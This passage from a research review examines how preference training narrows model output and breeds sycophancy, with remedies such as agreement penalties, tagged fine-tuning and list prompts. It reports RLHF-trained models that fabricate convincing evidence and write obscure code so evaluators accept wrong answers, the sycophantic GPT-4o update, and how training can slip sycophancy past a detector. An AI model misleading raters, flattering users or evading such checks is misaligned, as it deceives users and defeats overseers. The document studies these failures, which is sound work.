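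The paper splits the average gap into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_a q_a^2\right] - \sum_a p_a^2 \;=\; \text{variance} \;+\; \sum_a b_a^2 \;+\; 2\sum_a p_a b_a$$

Here $p_a$ is the target probability of answer $a$, $q_a$ is the model's probability, and $b_a$ is the model's average error over repeated training runs. The variance measures how much the model's probabilities differ between those runs. The variance and the squared errors can only increase how often answers match, but the last term can be negative and reduce it. For the model that says "tea" half the time in every run, the variance is zero, the squared errors add 0.08 and the last term subtracts 0.16, which gives the gap of −0.08.

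In the experiments, four small chat models learned from answers to three large surveys. Before this training, three of the four gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the respondents did. With enough examples, all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, some models started above the human level and others below it, and fine-tuning moved them towards it. The lesson for Olmo 3 is that a model can learn variety by imitation if its examples are varied. Surveys and short programs differ greatly from fiction, though, and a novelist's range is harder to sample than answers to a questionnaire.

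Preference training can also destroy variety because of how its objective is calculated. Methods such as DPO reward a model for widening the log-probability gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, and this gap can widen while both answers become less probable. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) found in *ECHO* that training can add nearly the same shift to a model's internal state at every position in every answer. In the failing models they measured, this shift lowered the log-probability of both answers by 15 to 65 per token, but changed the gap between them by less than 3 on average. Because the shift has so little effect on the training objective, it can keep growing until the model assigns nearly all probability to a single token.

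One Llama 2 model trained on driving decisions picked the best of several new answers 99.5 per cent of the time, but when it had to write, it repeated the fragment "textt" almost endlessly. Of the 17 base models trained with the ranking method that Li and colleagues mainly studied, 14 broke down in this way or cycled through forms of one word. Models trained with standard DPO at its usual settings did not, although they also showed the shared shift.

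This breakdown is much cruder than the narrowing in Tulu and Olmo 3, which still write fluently, so it probably doesn't explain their loss of variety. But it shows that a model can lose all its variety without any fault in the ratings. Ranking accuracy is also a poor warning sign of the breakdown. Across 17 training runs on a common preference dataset, the more accurately a model ranked new answers, the less often two public reward models scored its writing above the base model's.

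## Accuracy and honesty after training on approval

Preference training can also change how often a model's answers are true. Raters reward truth when they recognise it, but when they can't check an answer, agreement and a confident tone may sway them. Training on their approval might therefore make a model more accurate, or only more convincing. Developers can easily miss the difference because they often ask the same kind of people whether the training worked.

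### More approval without more right answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this problem on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote Python programs to solve hard algorithmic problems. The models were 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek Coder, far weaker than current ones.

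The researchers trained the question-answering model with PPO in two separate runs. One run used a reward model that predicted people's verdicts on arguments about such passages. The other used a general reward model fitted to about 39,000 comparisons from Arena. For the programming task, they had too few human ratings to fit a reward model. People in a pilot study had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests in the official set. This reward correlated 0.59 with people's verdicts, compared with a correlation of 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

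Afterwards, 35 experienced readers judged the arguments, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The students could write and run their own tests. None of the judges knew whether an output came from before or after the training. The last two rows of the table give the percentages before and after training.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, Arena reward | Programs |
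|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9 → 58.5 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0 → 65.1 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The models' true accuracy barely rose in any of the three runs. With two answers to choose from, an error rate of 58.5 per cent is worse than random guessing.

If we assume accuracy stayed constant, we can also use these figures to work out how much of the extra approval went to wrong outputs. The share of all outputs that were wrong but accepted rose by half the sum of the rise in approval and the rise in the evaluators' error rate. For programs, that is half of (14.3 + 14.4), or about 14 points, so nearly all the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the Arena reward, wrong answers account for about 8 of the 9.4 points of extra approval. With the task-specific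 reward, accepted wrong answers rose by about 11 points, while accepted right answers fell by about 5.

The evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence for wrong answers, but the trained version's evidence was more believable, for instance because it included statistics. Its arguments were also more consistent, whereas the earlier version's sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so the students had to rely on their own tests. One wrong program passed all four tests that a student wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the official ones.

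Between 71 and 90 per cent of the evaluators, depending on the run, made more mistakes judging the model's output after its training than before. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because the readers used their full three minutes both times and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (an average of 558 seconds, compared with 540).

The short time limit probably matters more. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes about a quarter of an hour to read, so nobody could check an argument properly in three minutes. But giving raters more time isn't enough. The error rate rose most in the run that used the task-specific reward model, which was trained on verdicts from people with no time limit. The scoring may also exaggerate the change a little, because Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" as a rejection. Some of the rise could come from evaluators who moved from unsure to mildly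 convinced, although on the questions they also became fully convinced of wrong answers more often.

Only the Arena run used ordinary preference ratings. The programming run is better understood as a test of what happens when the reward depends only on what a hurried person would check.

### When truth earns the reward

Wen and colleagues also trained both models on correctness, rewarding an answer only if it was right and a program only if it passed every official test. Accuracy rose, and evaluators accepted wrong outputs as correct much less often than after training on approval. But the evaluators' approval rose only slightly in some cases and fell in others. When judging answers to questions, they often chose "unsure", because the reward had not encouraged the model to argue well. A developer who compared the two kinds of training by approval alone could easily have chosen the one that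 made people worse at spotting mistakes.

The reward did not depend on anyone's opinion, so this was not preference training. But selecting answers with an ordinary reward model also reduced some forms of sycophancy in Sharma's experiments. In these cases, the reward followed the truth on the questions tested. Reward models learn to do that wherever raters can tell a right answer from a wrong one. So training on approval probably makes a model more accurate on questions its raters can check, but more misleading on questions they can't.

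Automatic checks avoid the problem in mathematics and programming, but no such check exists for advice about a quarrel. Even where checks exist, a model can learn to pass a weak one without doing the task correctly.

### Training a model to be warm

Training on approval could also lower accuracy indirectly, if it made models warmer and warmth made them less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether warmth reduces accuracy. They took real conversations between people and chatbots and had a language model rewrite each answer to sound warmer while keeping its content. They then fine-tuned five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten answers. The small training set had 1,617 conversations, according to the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic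 makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). The fine-tuning used no ratings or preference training.

The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests of factual knowledge. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points, from original error rates of between 4 and 35 per cent. (The abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is well above these averages and presumably describes the worst conditions.)

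In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the work (2026), which has the same title, most models dismiss the idea that coughing can stop a heart attack, but a warm model might call it "an interesting response".

The gap in error rates between warm and original models varied with the emotion the user expressed. It widened to 11.9 points when users mentioned feeling sad and narrowed to 5.2 when they expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no clear difference. When users suggested a wrong answer, such as London as the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher if users also expressed an emotion.

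Ibrahim and colleagues take the 11 points as a sign that warmth makes models more sycophantic. But the warm models were already about 7 points worse when the user suggested nothing, so at most 4 points come from extra deference. Even those 4 may partly reflect higher starting error rates. In the main analysis, warmth multiplied the odds of a mistake by about 1.5, which raises an error rate of 15 per cent to 21 per cent, but one of 35 per cent to 45 per cent. Users' wrong suggestions also raised the original models' error rates, so the same multiplication would have produced a wider gap.

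### Is warmth the cause?

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Instructing three of the models to be warm, without training them, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

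In the most informative control, three of the larger models were fine-tuned on the same conversations with the answers rewritten to be cold (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). Depending on the condition, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. So fine-tuning on those conversations didn't necessarily make a model less accurate.

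Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that this leaves out the most obvious comparison, training on the same answers without rewriting them. They rebuilt a larger version of the dataset, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters each on the original answers and, separately, on warm rewrites. The table shows the average change across the three models, in percentage points, relative to the untrained versions.

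| Test | Original answers | Warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Common falsehoods | −7 | −6 |
| Trivia | −7 | −7 |
| Medical questions | −5 | −5 |
| Honesty under pressure | −3 | +5 |

On the three tests of knowledge, training on the unaltered answers reduced the models' accuracy as much as training on the warm ones. The fourth test measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when a prompt pressures it. The average scores on this test don't show how much the models differed. Honesty rose by more than 30 points in the Qwen model with either kind of training and fell in the other two.

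Shi and colleagues conclude that the root of the problem is a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests, not warmth. Their result explains how a small model could lose accuracy without becoming warmer. It is harder to apply to the larger models, which kept their accuracy after cold training. Shi's models were trained on roughly ten times as many conversations, so they may have changed more during training. The only model in the earlier study that lost general knowledge was the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which had no cold version for comparison.

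The cold control could have hidden some damage from the fine-tuning, because concise, direct answers may do better on factual tests. Training the larger models on original, warm and cold versions of the same answers would settle most of the disagreement.

A second experiment by Shi and colleagues used 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. Models that learned a warm tone for every subject kept nearly all their knowledge, but their honesty under pressure fell by an average of 15 points. Models that learned a different tone for each subject gained about 2 points. However, the second group had also learned to answer firmly when a prompt invited sycophancy, which is the skill the test measures, so indiscriminate warmth may not explain the difference.

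The two teams' findings also differ on emotional users. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to questions, and the Llama model's trivia scores fell by 5 points with warm training and by 4 without it. The DeepSeek model's scores fell by 1 point with warm training and by 4 without it. These results don't show that emotional users generally get worse answers from warm models than from others, though averaging over the four emotions may have hidden an effect of sadness.

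The warm rewriting probably also changed more than the tone. Ibrahim and colleagues say it added empathy, informal language, words such as "we", and "validating language". Validation is close to agreement, and a model that learns to tell people their feelings make sense may also start telling them their factual claims are right. The experiment therefore mixes two kinds of agreeableness, a warm tone and agreement, that the rating studies keep separate.

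None of this involved training on anyone's approval. The closest example is a single preliminary run in which Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make a small Qwen model more empathetic. It worked, but the model also recalled fewer facts, was less honest about its beliefs and was slightly more sycophantic. Rewarding warmth can evidently have these side effects. Ordinary ratings may not reward warmth, though, since PRISM participants gave hardly any credit for friendly phrases.

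### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A problem of this kind reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

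In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company trained and tested the GPT‑4o update. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) called the first explanation "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

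OpenAI's reinforcement learning combined several reward signals, covering whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users liked it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback, which sometimes favours agreeable answers, probably made the shift larger.

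The two statements don't quite agree about thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. OpenAI describes it in the first as something it uses to train its models generally, but in the second it is an additional signal that came with this update. OpenAI may have used the feedback before in another form, but neither statement explains the difference.

An invented example shows how a modest new signal could have such a large effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 points lower than a frank one on the main signal and 0.5 points higher on user feedback. If the main signal has 70 per cent of the weight and feedback has 30, the flattering answer scores 0.06 points lower overall. If the split is 60 to 40, it scores 0.02 points higher. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, a model that flattered people 30 per cent of the time before training would do so 0.1 per cent of the time under the first weighting and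 76 per cent under the second. Real training only approaches the optimum these figures assume, but the example shows how changes that each seem harmless can together change a model's behaviour.

### Why the tests missed it

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk internally for some time, but its launch checks didn't test for it. OpenAI had to choose between the experts' impressions and the positive numbers, and it released the model.

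The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal that the update had added to the reward. If users tend to give flattering answers a thumbs-up, a model trained on that feedback will also do well in a test that counts it. Similarly, Wen's evaluators gave higher approval to a model that had become no more accurate.

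User feedback also helped reveal the problem within two days of the full release. OpenAI doesn't explain why this much larger group of users reacted differently from the test group. Users may have enjoyed one flattering answer but tired of repeated flattery, or they may have noticed the flattery only after others began to complain.

OpenAI's account is good evidence on some points, because the company knows what it put into the reward and what its tests showed, and it had no obvious reason to invent a failure of its own judgement. We can be fairly confident that user approval was one of the training signals, and that OpenAI released the model partly because test users liked it, though the company later came to consider it sycophantic.

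The account is much weaker evidence of what caused the shift. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It changed several things at once and has published no comparison of the same update with and without the thumbs signal, and outsiders can't repeat the training to make one. The signal might therefore account for most of the change or very little of it. OpenAI also gives no figures for how sycophantic the model was, how much weight each signal had or how strongly the test group preferred the new version.

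OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch checks and to let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a release even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early and announce even subtle updates. In its first statement, it had promised to rely more on long-term user satisfaction and to offer a choice of personalities. Long-term satisfaction is not obviously a safer target, because people in the three-week experiment on sycophantic chatbots kept finding the sycophantic version more helpful.

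### How sycophantic current models are

For major launches, OpenAI describes its safety tests in a system card, a public report on the new model. Readers can compare sycophancy results between companies only if the companies use the same test conversations and the same definition of sycophancy. Definitions vary even among independent tests. One benchmark, SycEval, counts any change of answer after a scripted objection as sycophancy, even when the model corrects a mistake. Another, ELEPHANT, can count sympathy for a user's feelings as sycophancy.

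*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) makes these criticisms and scores sycophancy separately from failures to respond to what the user is going through. A language model plays the user and adapts to the chatbot's replies over ten turns, five from each side. In one example, a team leader suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose and wants help with a complaint. A chatbot is sycophantic if it says the delay was deliberate because the user insists on it, and it fails on the other scale if it corrects the complaint but ignores the user's frustration. An AI judge gives each conversation a score from 1 to 4, and anything above 1 is a failure.

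With an ordinary system prompt, Grok 4.6 failed on sycophancy in 26.2 per cent of 390 conversations, GPT-6 Astra in 27.4, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 42.3, GLM 5.3 in 55.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64.4. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 fell between Grok and Gemini. The two lowest rates have a margin of error of about four points either way, so the difference between Grok and Astra could easily be chance. About a third of all failures were severe enough to change the reply's recommendation or to persist after the user pushed back. The most common fault was giving up a well-supported position under pressure, which happened in a third of the conversations on average.

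These percentages don't measure how often people encounter sycophancy in everyday use. The researchers created two versions of each scenario and, where possible, kept the one in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had failed, so the set is harder than ordinary conversation and probably hardest on DeepSeek. Gemini 3.8 Flash drafted the scenarios, and a smaller relative of GLM 5.3 was the judge, though it agreed with human labels about as well as people agreed with one another.

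Pulipaka and colleagues emphasise that 94 per cent of the failures came after the chatbot's first reply. Four of the five replies come after the first, so an even spread would give 80 per cent. Sycophancy does seem to build up under pressure, and a single-question test would miss much of it, but the effect is smaller than one would infer from the 94 per cent alone.

Telling the models to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, to 3.1 per cent for Astra and 7.4 per cent for Gemini. So the models can hold their position but often don't by default. The instruction also made their replies colder. In another 110 conversations, the rate of failure to respond properly to the user's feelings and choices rose from 0.9 to 15.5 per cent for Astra and from 5.5 to 41.8 per cent for Gemini. Grok already failed in 26.4 per cent of them with the ordinary prompt.

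Naveed and Fain couldn't tell whether their accuracy-first chatbot got lower ratings for disagreeing or for its manner. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, an accuracy prompt made two of four models colder, even though it expressly allowed warmth. Some of the lower ratings may therefore have been a fair response to a brusque chatbot rather than a sign that people dislike hearing the truth.

### Whether approval still enters training

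After the rollback, OpenAI still listed whether users like an answer among the things it considers when choosing reward signals. It also defended thumbs-down feedback, saying that it usually means something went wrong. OpenAI never promised to stop training on user approval. There is no public information on how much weight such signals have in the models of late 2026.

The sycophancy of current models therefore can't be confidently attributed to user approval, and removing that approval from training might not eliminate it. Pulipaka and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which models became sycophantic even though the researchers had carefully filtered the training data. One study used preference methods such as DPO, and the other used supervised fine-tuning.

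## Tests of ways to correct the bias

Developers can try to correct the bias by asking raters a different question, adjusting the reward, changing the training data, rewording the prompt or stopping training on approval. Researchers have tested the cheaper changes most. Rewording a prompt costs almost nothing, while a new set of human ratings can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

### Asking different questions, or different people

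Developers can ask raters directly which answer is more original. West and Potts did, but they didn't train a model on the results. Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, trained two small chat models on creativity ratings. They collected more than 200,000 responses that people had written for over 30 psychological tests of creativity, such as thinking of new uses for an object. Between two and 75 raters had scored each response for creativity. The researchers built 42,058 pairs from the English responses, counted the higher-scoring response in each pair as the winner, and trained the models on the pairs with a modified form of DPO.

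They report that the models wrote more novel, diverse and surprising answers than GPT-4o without losing quality. But all their preference-trained models learned from creativity scores, including the ones trained with ordinary DPO, so the experiment can't show how much the new question contributed. Measuring that would require a second model trained on ordinary preference ratings of the same responses.

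The researchers also used a statistical model of each rater to drop those whose scores carried little information. This removes careless raters, but it may also remove people with an unusual idea of what is creative, because their scores may look just as uninformative.

Even when raters score accuracy separately, assertive wording can lead them to miss errors, as Hosking and colleagues found. Separate scores also help only if developers don't combine them, and Tulu's developers averaged theirs.

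Using experts to correct the bias has been only partly tested. Reward models trained on expert edits gave somewhat higher scores to passages with creative phrases, but nobody seems to have trained one language model on expert ratings and another on lay ratings of the same answers. Using experts may also just replace one taste with another, such as the house style of American writing programmes.

Having someone other than the prompt's author rate the answers is only a proposal so far, based on an untested conjecture by Shapira and colleagues. Independent raters are less likely to share the user's mistaken belief, but if 40 per cent of people hold a misconception, roughly 40 per cent of independent raters will too, compared with all of the users who stated it. A stranger may also be worse at judging whether an answer met the user's needs.

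Giving raters a way to check facts would address the problem that Sharma's crowdworkers faced, but I know of no experiment that compared models trained on ratings made with and without such help. Wen's programming students, who could run their own tests, still accepted almost half of the trained model's wrong programs. More time might have helped them, but it would make each rating more expensive.

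### A penalty for agreement

Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected reward models with extra training pairs. Another method leaves the reward model unchanged but subtracts a penalty from its score whenever an answer agrees with the user. Shapira and colleagues worked out how large the penalty must be to stop training from increasing sycophancy.

Consider a prompt that states a false belief, which the starting model endorses with probability q. Let $M_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's agreeing answers, and $M_0$ the average over its corrections. Since training multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, the odds of agreement afterwards are

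$$\frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{M_1}{M_0}$$

Subtracting a penalty λ from the score of every agreeing answer multiplies these odds by $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$. They return to their starting value when $e^{\lambda/\beta} = M_1/M_0$, so the penalty is

$$\lambda = \beta \log \frac{M_1}{M_0}$$

or zero if $M_1$ is smaller than $M_0$.

Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty is the smallest correction that works, meaning that it keeps the model as close as possible (in KL divergence) to the one ordinary training would produce. Two models can differ in how often they agree with the user, in what they write when they agree, and in what they write when they don't. Because the penalty is the same for every agreeing answer, it changes only how often the model agrees, and it changes that no more than necessary.

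In the earlier example, training at β = 0.1 raised the rate of agreement from 30 to 76 per cent. A penalty of 0.20, equal to the gap in scores, would have kept it at 30 per cent. But the mean gap is the right penalty only when all agreeing answers share one score and all corrections share another. Suppose one agreeing answer in ten scores 1 and every other answer, agreeing or not, scores 0. The mean gap is then 0.1, but the formula gives a penalty of 0.16 at β = 1 and 0.77 at β = 0.1. Lowering β strengthens the optimisation, which then concentrates more on the few high-scoring answers, so a developer who lowers β has to recalculate the penalty.

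The formula also aims only to keep sycophancy at its starting level, and Sharma and colleagues found that their models were already sycophantic before reinforcement learning. Because a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, Shapira and colleagues suggest a single average penalty, which allows sycophancy to rise on some prompts if it falls on others. The penalty applies only where the user is wrong, so someone has to identify those cases. A developer who could do that reliably might do better to reward the correct answer directly.

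### A test of such a penalty

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tested a similar penalty on comments about poems. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a sycophancy score from a reward model's internal activations. They trained the probe on about 400 examples, scaled its score to vary three-quarters as much as the reward, and subtracted the scaled score from the reward.

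In the sycophancy test, a model commented on each poem three times, once with no opinion from the user, once after the user said they really liked the poem, and once after the user said they really disliked it. GPT-4 then judged which comments were more positive. Starling-LM, a chat model, commented more positively than it had with no opinion for 70 per cent of poems when the user liked them and 7 per cent when the user disliked them, a gap of 63 points. A model that ignored the user's opinion would have a gap near zero.

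The main test used best-of-N sampling on 300 poems, with up to 32 comments to choose from. As N grew, selecting with the ordinary reward model, UltraRM, widened the gap, while selecting with the penalised reward narrowed it. With a second reward model, Starling-RM, the ordinary reward already narrowed the gap and the penalty narrowed it further.

Papadatos and Freedman didn't measure the quality of the selected comments. One of the probe's four training sets labelled positive or negative comments as sycophantic and neutral ones as not, so the probe could have learned to favour noncommittal comments. That would narrow the gap without making the feedback more honest. The researchers also selected among only 32 comments, which is fairly weak optimisation, instead of training a language model on the penalised reward.

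Shapira and colleagues treat Papadatos and Freedman's experiment as empirical support for their own penalty. The experiment supports the general idea of subtracting a measure of agreement, but it doesn't test Shapira and colleagues' formula, because Papadatos and Freedman set the size of their penalty by a rule of thumb. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy is only theoretical, and that the important question is whether a penalty can reduce sycophancy without losing the other benefits of preference training.

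### How a model can get around the detector

A sycophancy detector can penalise correct answers. When Papadatos and Freedman trained their probe only on questions of opinion, it gave any agreement a positive sycophancy score, even agreement that the earth is round. To correct this, they added examples in which the user was right.

A detector can also miss some sycophantic answers, and training will then favour those answers. For instance, a model can endorse a belief without stating it by mentioning only the facts that support it. Suppose agreeing answers score 0.2 above corrections, the starting model agrees 30 per cent of the time, and the detector catches 95 per cent of agreeing answers and subtracts 1 from the score of each. At β = 0.1, training almost eliminates the answers the detector catches, and the total share of agreeing answers falls to 14 per cent. At β = 0.05, the answers it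 misses become so common that the total share rises to 54 per cent. In both cases the detector would flag almost no answers.

A developer therefore needs a second measure of sycophancy that plays no part in training, preferably one based on people reading the answers.

### Rewarding unusual answers

The changes to DPO in Creative Preference Optimization are a separate remedy from its creativity ratings. Ordinary DPO gives every pair of answers the same weight. Ismayilzada and colleagues multiply each pair's contribution by

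$$w = \lambda_d\,\text{diversity} + \lambda_n\,\text{novelty} + \lambda_s\,\text{surprise} + \lambda_q\,\text{quality}$$

where all four scores, each scaled from 0 to 1, describe the preferred answer, and the developer sets the λ values. Diversity is the answer's average distance in meaning from the other preferred answers to the prompt. Surprise is how improbable the answer is according to another language model, roughly the reverse of typicality. Quality is a reward model's score. Novelty compares how far apart in meaning the answer's words are with the same figure for the other preferred answers. Since this measure ignores the direction of the difference, an unusually repetitive answer could count as novel too.

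The weights can overrule a majority of raters. In the earlier example, the aroma poem beat the adenosine poem 73 to 27. If their weights are 0.2 and 0.8, the aroma poem's wins count for 14.6 and the adenosine poem's for 21.6, so the model is trained to prefer the adenosine poem about 60 per cent of the time. A developer who thinks the raters are too conventional may want this, but the raters' preference was also the main evidence of which poem was better. Human ratings still offer some protection, because gibberish gets no extra weight unless a rater preferred it.

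Chung and colleagues (2025) had earlier weighted DPO by diversity alone, which is the same formula with the other three λ values set to zero. Diverse Preference Optimization, by Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), instead changes which pairs are used in training. Song describes it as keeping rare, high-quality answers. Ismayilzada and colleagues say that both methods increased diversity with little effect on quality.

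Their models did better than versions trained with ordinary DPO on the same data, in both automated tests and human evaluations. The human evaluations are better evidence, because the automated tests measured diversity, novelty and surprise, which the training had rewarded.

The quality score came from one of the public Skywork reward models, and Bharadwaj and colleagues found that models trained on Skywork's comparisons gave padded and vague answers higher scores than people did. Using such a model to filter unusual answers for quality may discard the ones the method was meant to protect.

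### Keeping the variety that a model had before

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the variety in Olmo 3's Think models before their preference training began. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, tried to prevent that loss. The annotations are short descriptive tags, not human ratings.

A language model first adds tags, such as the topic, location and people involved, to the base model's training text. The base model learns to write tags and then a text that fits them. The example answers used for fine-tuning also have tags, but the training ignores errors in predicting them, so the model learns how to answer well on a given subject without learning to limit itself to the examples' narrow range of subjects. When someone asks the finished model for a story, it first writes its own tags, which might set the story in Baghdad, and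 then writes the story.

Springer and colleagues trained models of three sizes and scored how much the models' stories varied in eight respects, including genre, location and the main character's name. A higher score means more variety.

| Parameters | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with tags | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
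| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

The paper emphasises the 85 per cent, which is the best of the three results. Any loss of accuracy was small. Average scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning were within about a point of the ordinary models', and the largest model solved 36.4 per cent of school mathematics problems, compared with 35.4 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning.

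How much the tags lower story quality is less certain. The same model, Qwen3-30B, wrote the tags, measured the variety of the stories and judged their quality. One sample story from the tagged model follows a soaring crime rate with "a sudden, alarming decline in the medical field". This is unusual, but a reader would probably call it a mistake.

The method also has to start with the base model's training, because adding tags only during fine-tuning left diversity close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. A developer therefore can't use it to repair an existing model. Springer and colleagues didn't test preference training. If raters favoured stories about lighthouses, a later preference stage could teach the model to choose lighthouse tags, unless the developer excluded the tags from that stage too.

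*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) tests *selective layer restoration*, which puts some of the base model's layers back into a finished model. In three model families, this method gave more varied answers than the others compared on questions with many correct answers, and few of its answers were wrong. It requires access to the weights of both models, which users of ChatGPT or Claude don't have.

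### Asking for several answers at once

Users of any chatbot can try to correct the bias by changing the prompt. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model is asked five times for a joke about coffee and answers each time that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. With verbalized sampling, the method they propose, the user instead asks for five jokes together with the probability of each. The model then gives five different jokes, including "Cold brew is just coffee that took a gap year to find itself", with a stated probability of 0.07.

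"Verbalized Sampling" argues that training narrows a model's answers separately for each kind of request. A model asked for one joke will most likely give a familiar one, but if asked for several jokes with their probabilities, it will most likely give a varied set. A user can also ask for answers with probabilities below some threshold, and in tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, lowering the threshold increased variety. The stated probabilities don't have to be accurate for this to work.

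Zhang and colleagues tested the method on poems, stories and jokes, and also tried asking for a list of five without probabilities. The first three rows of the table give a computed diversity score out of 100, averaged over several models. The last three give people's ratings of how different two answers were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | One answer at a time | List of five | Five with probabilities |
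|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, computed | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, computed | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, computed | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, rated by people | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, rated by people | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, rated by people | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The paper's claim of 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity comes from comparing the last column with the first. But the plain list alone produces 59 to 89 per cent of the computed gain, depending on the task. The probabilities seem to matter more in the human ratings of poems and stories, but hardly at all in those of jokes.

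The paper also claims a 25.7 per cent improvement in "human evaluation scores". In that study people rated diversity, not quality or preference, and the figure matches the rise for poems, from 1.90 to 2.39. An AI judge assessed quality. The basic version of verbalized sampling lowered the judge's scores somewhat, mainly for smaller models, but a version that asks the model to reason first avoided the loss on larger ones.

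Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, found even less benefit from asking for probabilities. They measured coverage, the summed quality scores of the distinct answers divided by the highest possible total. With 50 answers to open-ended questions, GPT-4o reached 11.0 per cent when asked to list as many answers as it could and 8.7 per cent when the same prompt also asked for probabilities. For a small Llama model the figures were 10.0 and 9.2 per cent. Zhang's original prompt did about as well on these questions as a plain request in the same format, but both did worse than the best list prompt. A user who wants variety can therefore leave out the probabilities and ask for many answers.

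Asking for long lists can also lower the quality of the answers. For a model picked at random from the 18 that Liu and colleagues tested, asking for a list instead of one answer at a time raised the number of distinct answers from 13.7 to 27.8 out of 50. The average quality score fell from 4.9 to 3.7, and on another set of questions the answers were about two-thirds shorter. Later answers in a list also tended to be worse than earlier ones. The quality scores came from a Skywork reward model, so part of the fall may be a penalty for short answers.

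These results suggest that training hides much of a model's variety without destroying it. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from about 1.1 million poems by 16 open-weight models. The models often repeated themselves on common subjects, but their diversity approached that of human poets when prompts were especially rare or unusual. The paper recommends asking explicitly for unique content. But prompting may not recover all of the hidden variety. When Springer and colleagues asked chat models for several stories at once, the stories became more varied but remained less varied than the base models' stories.

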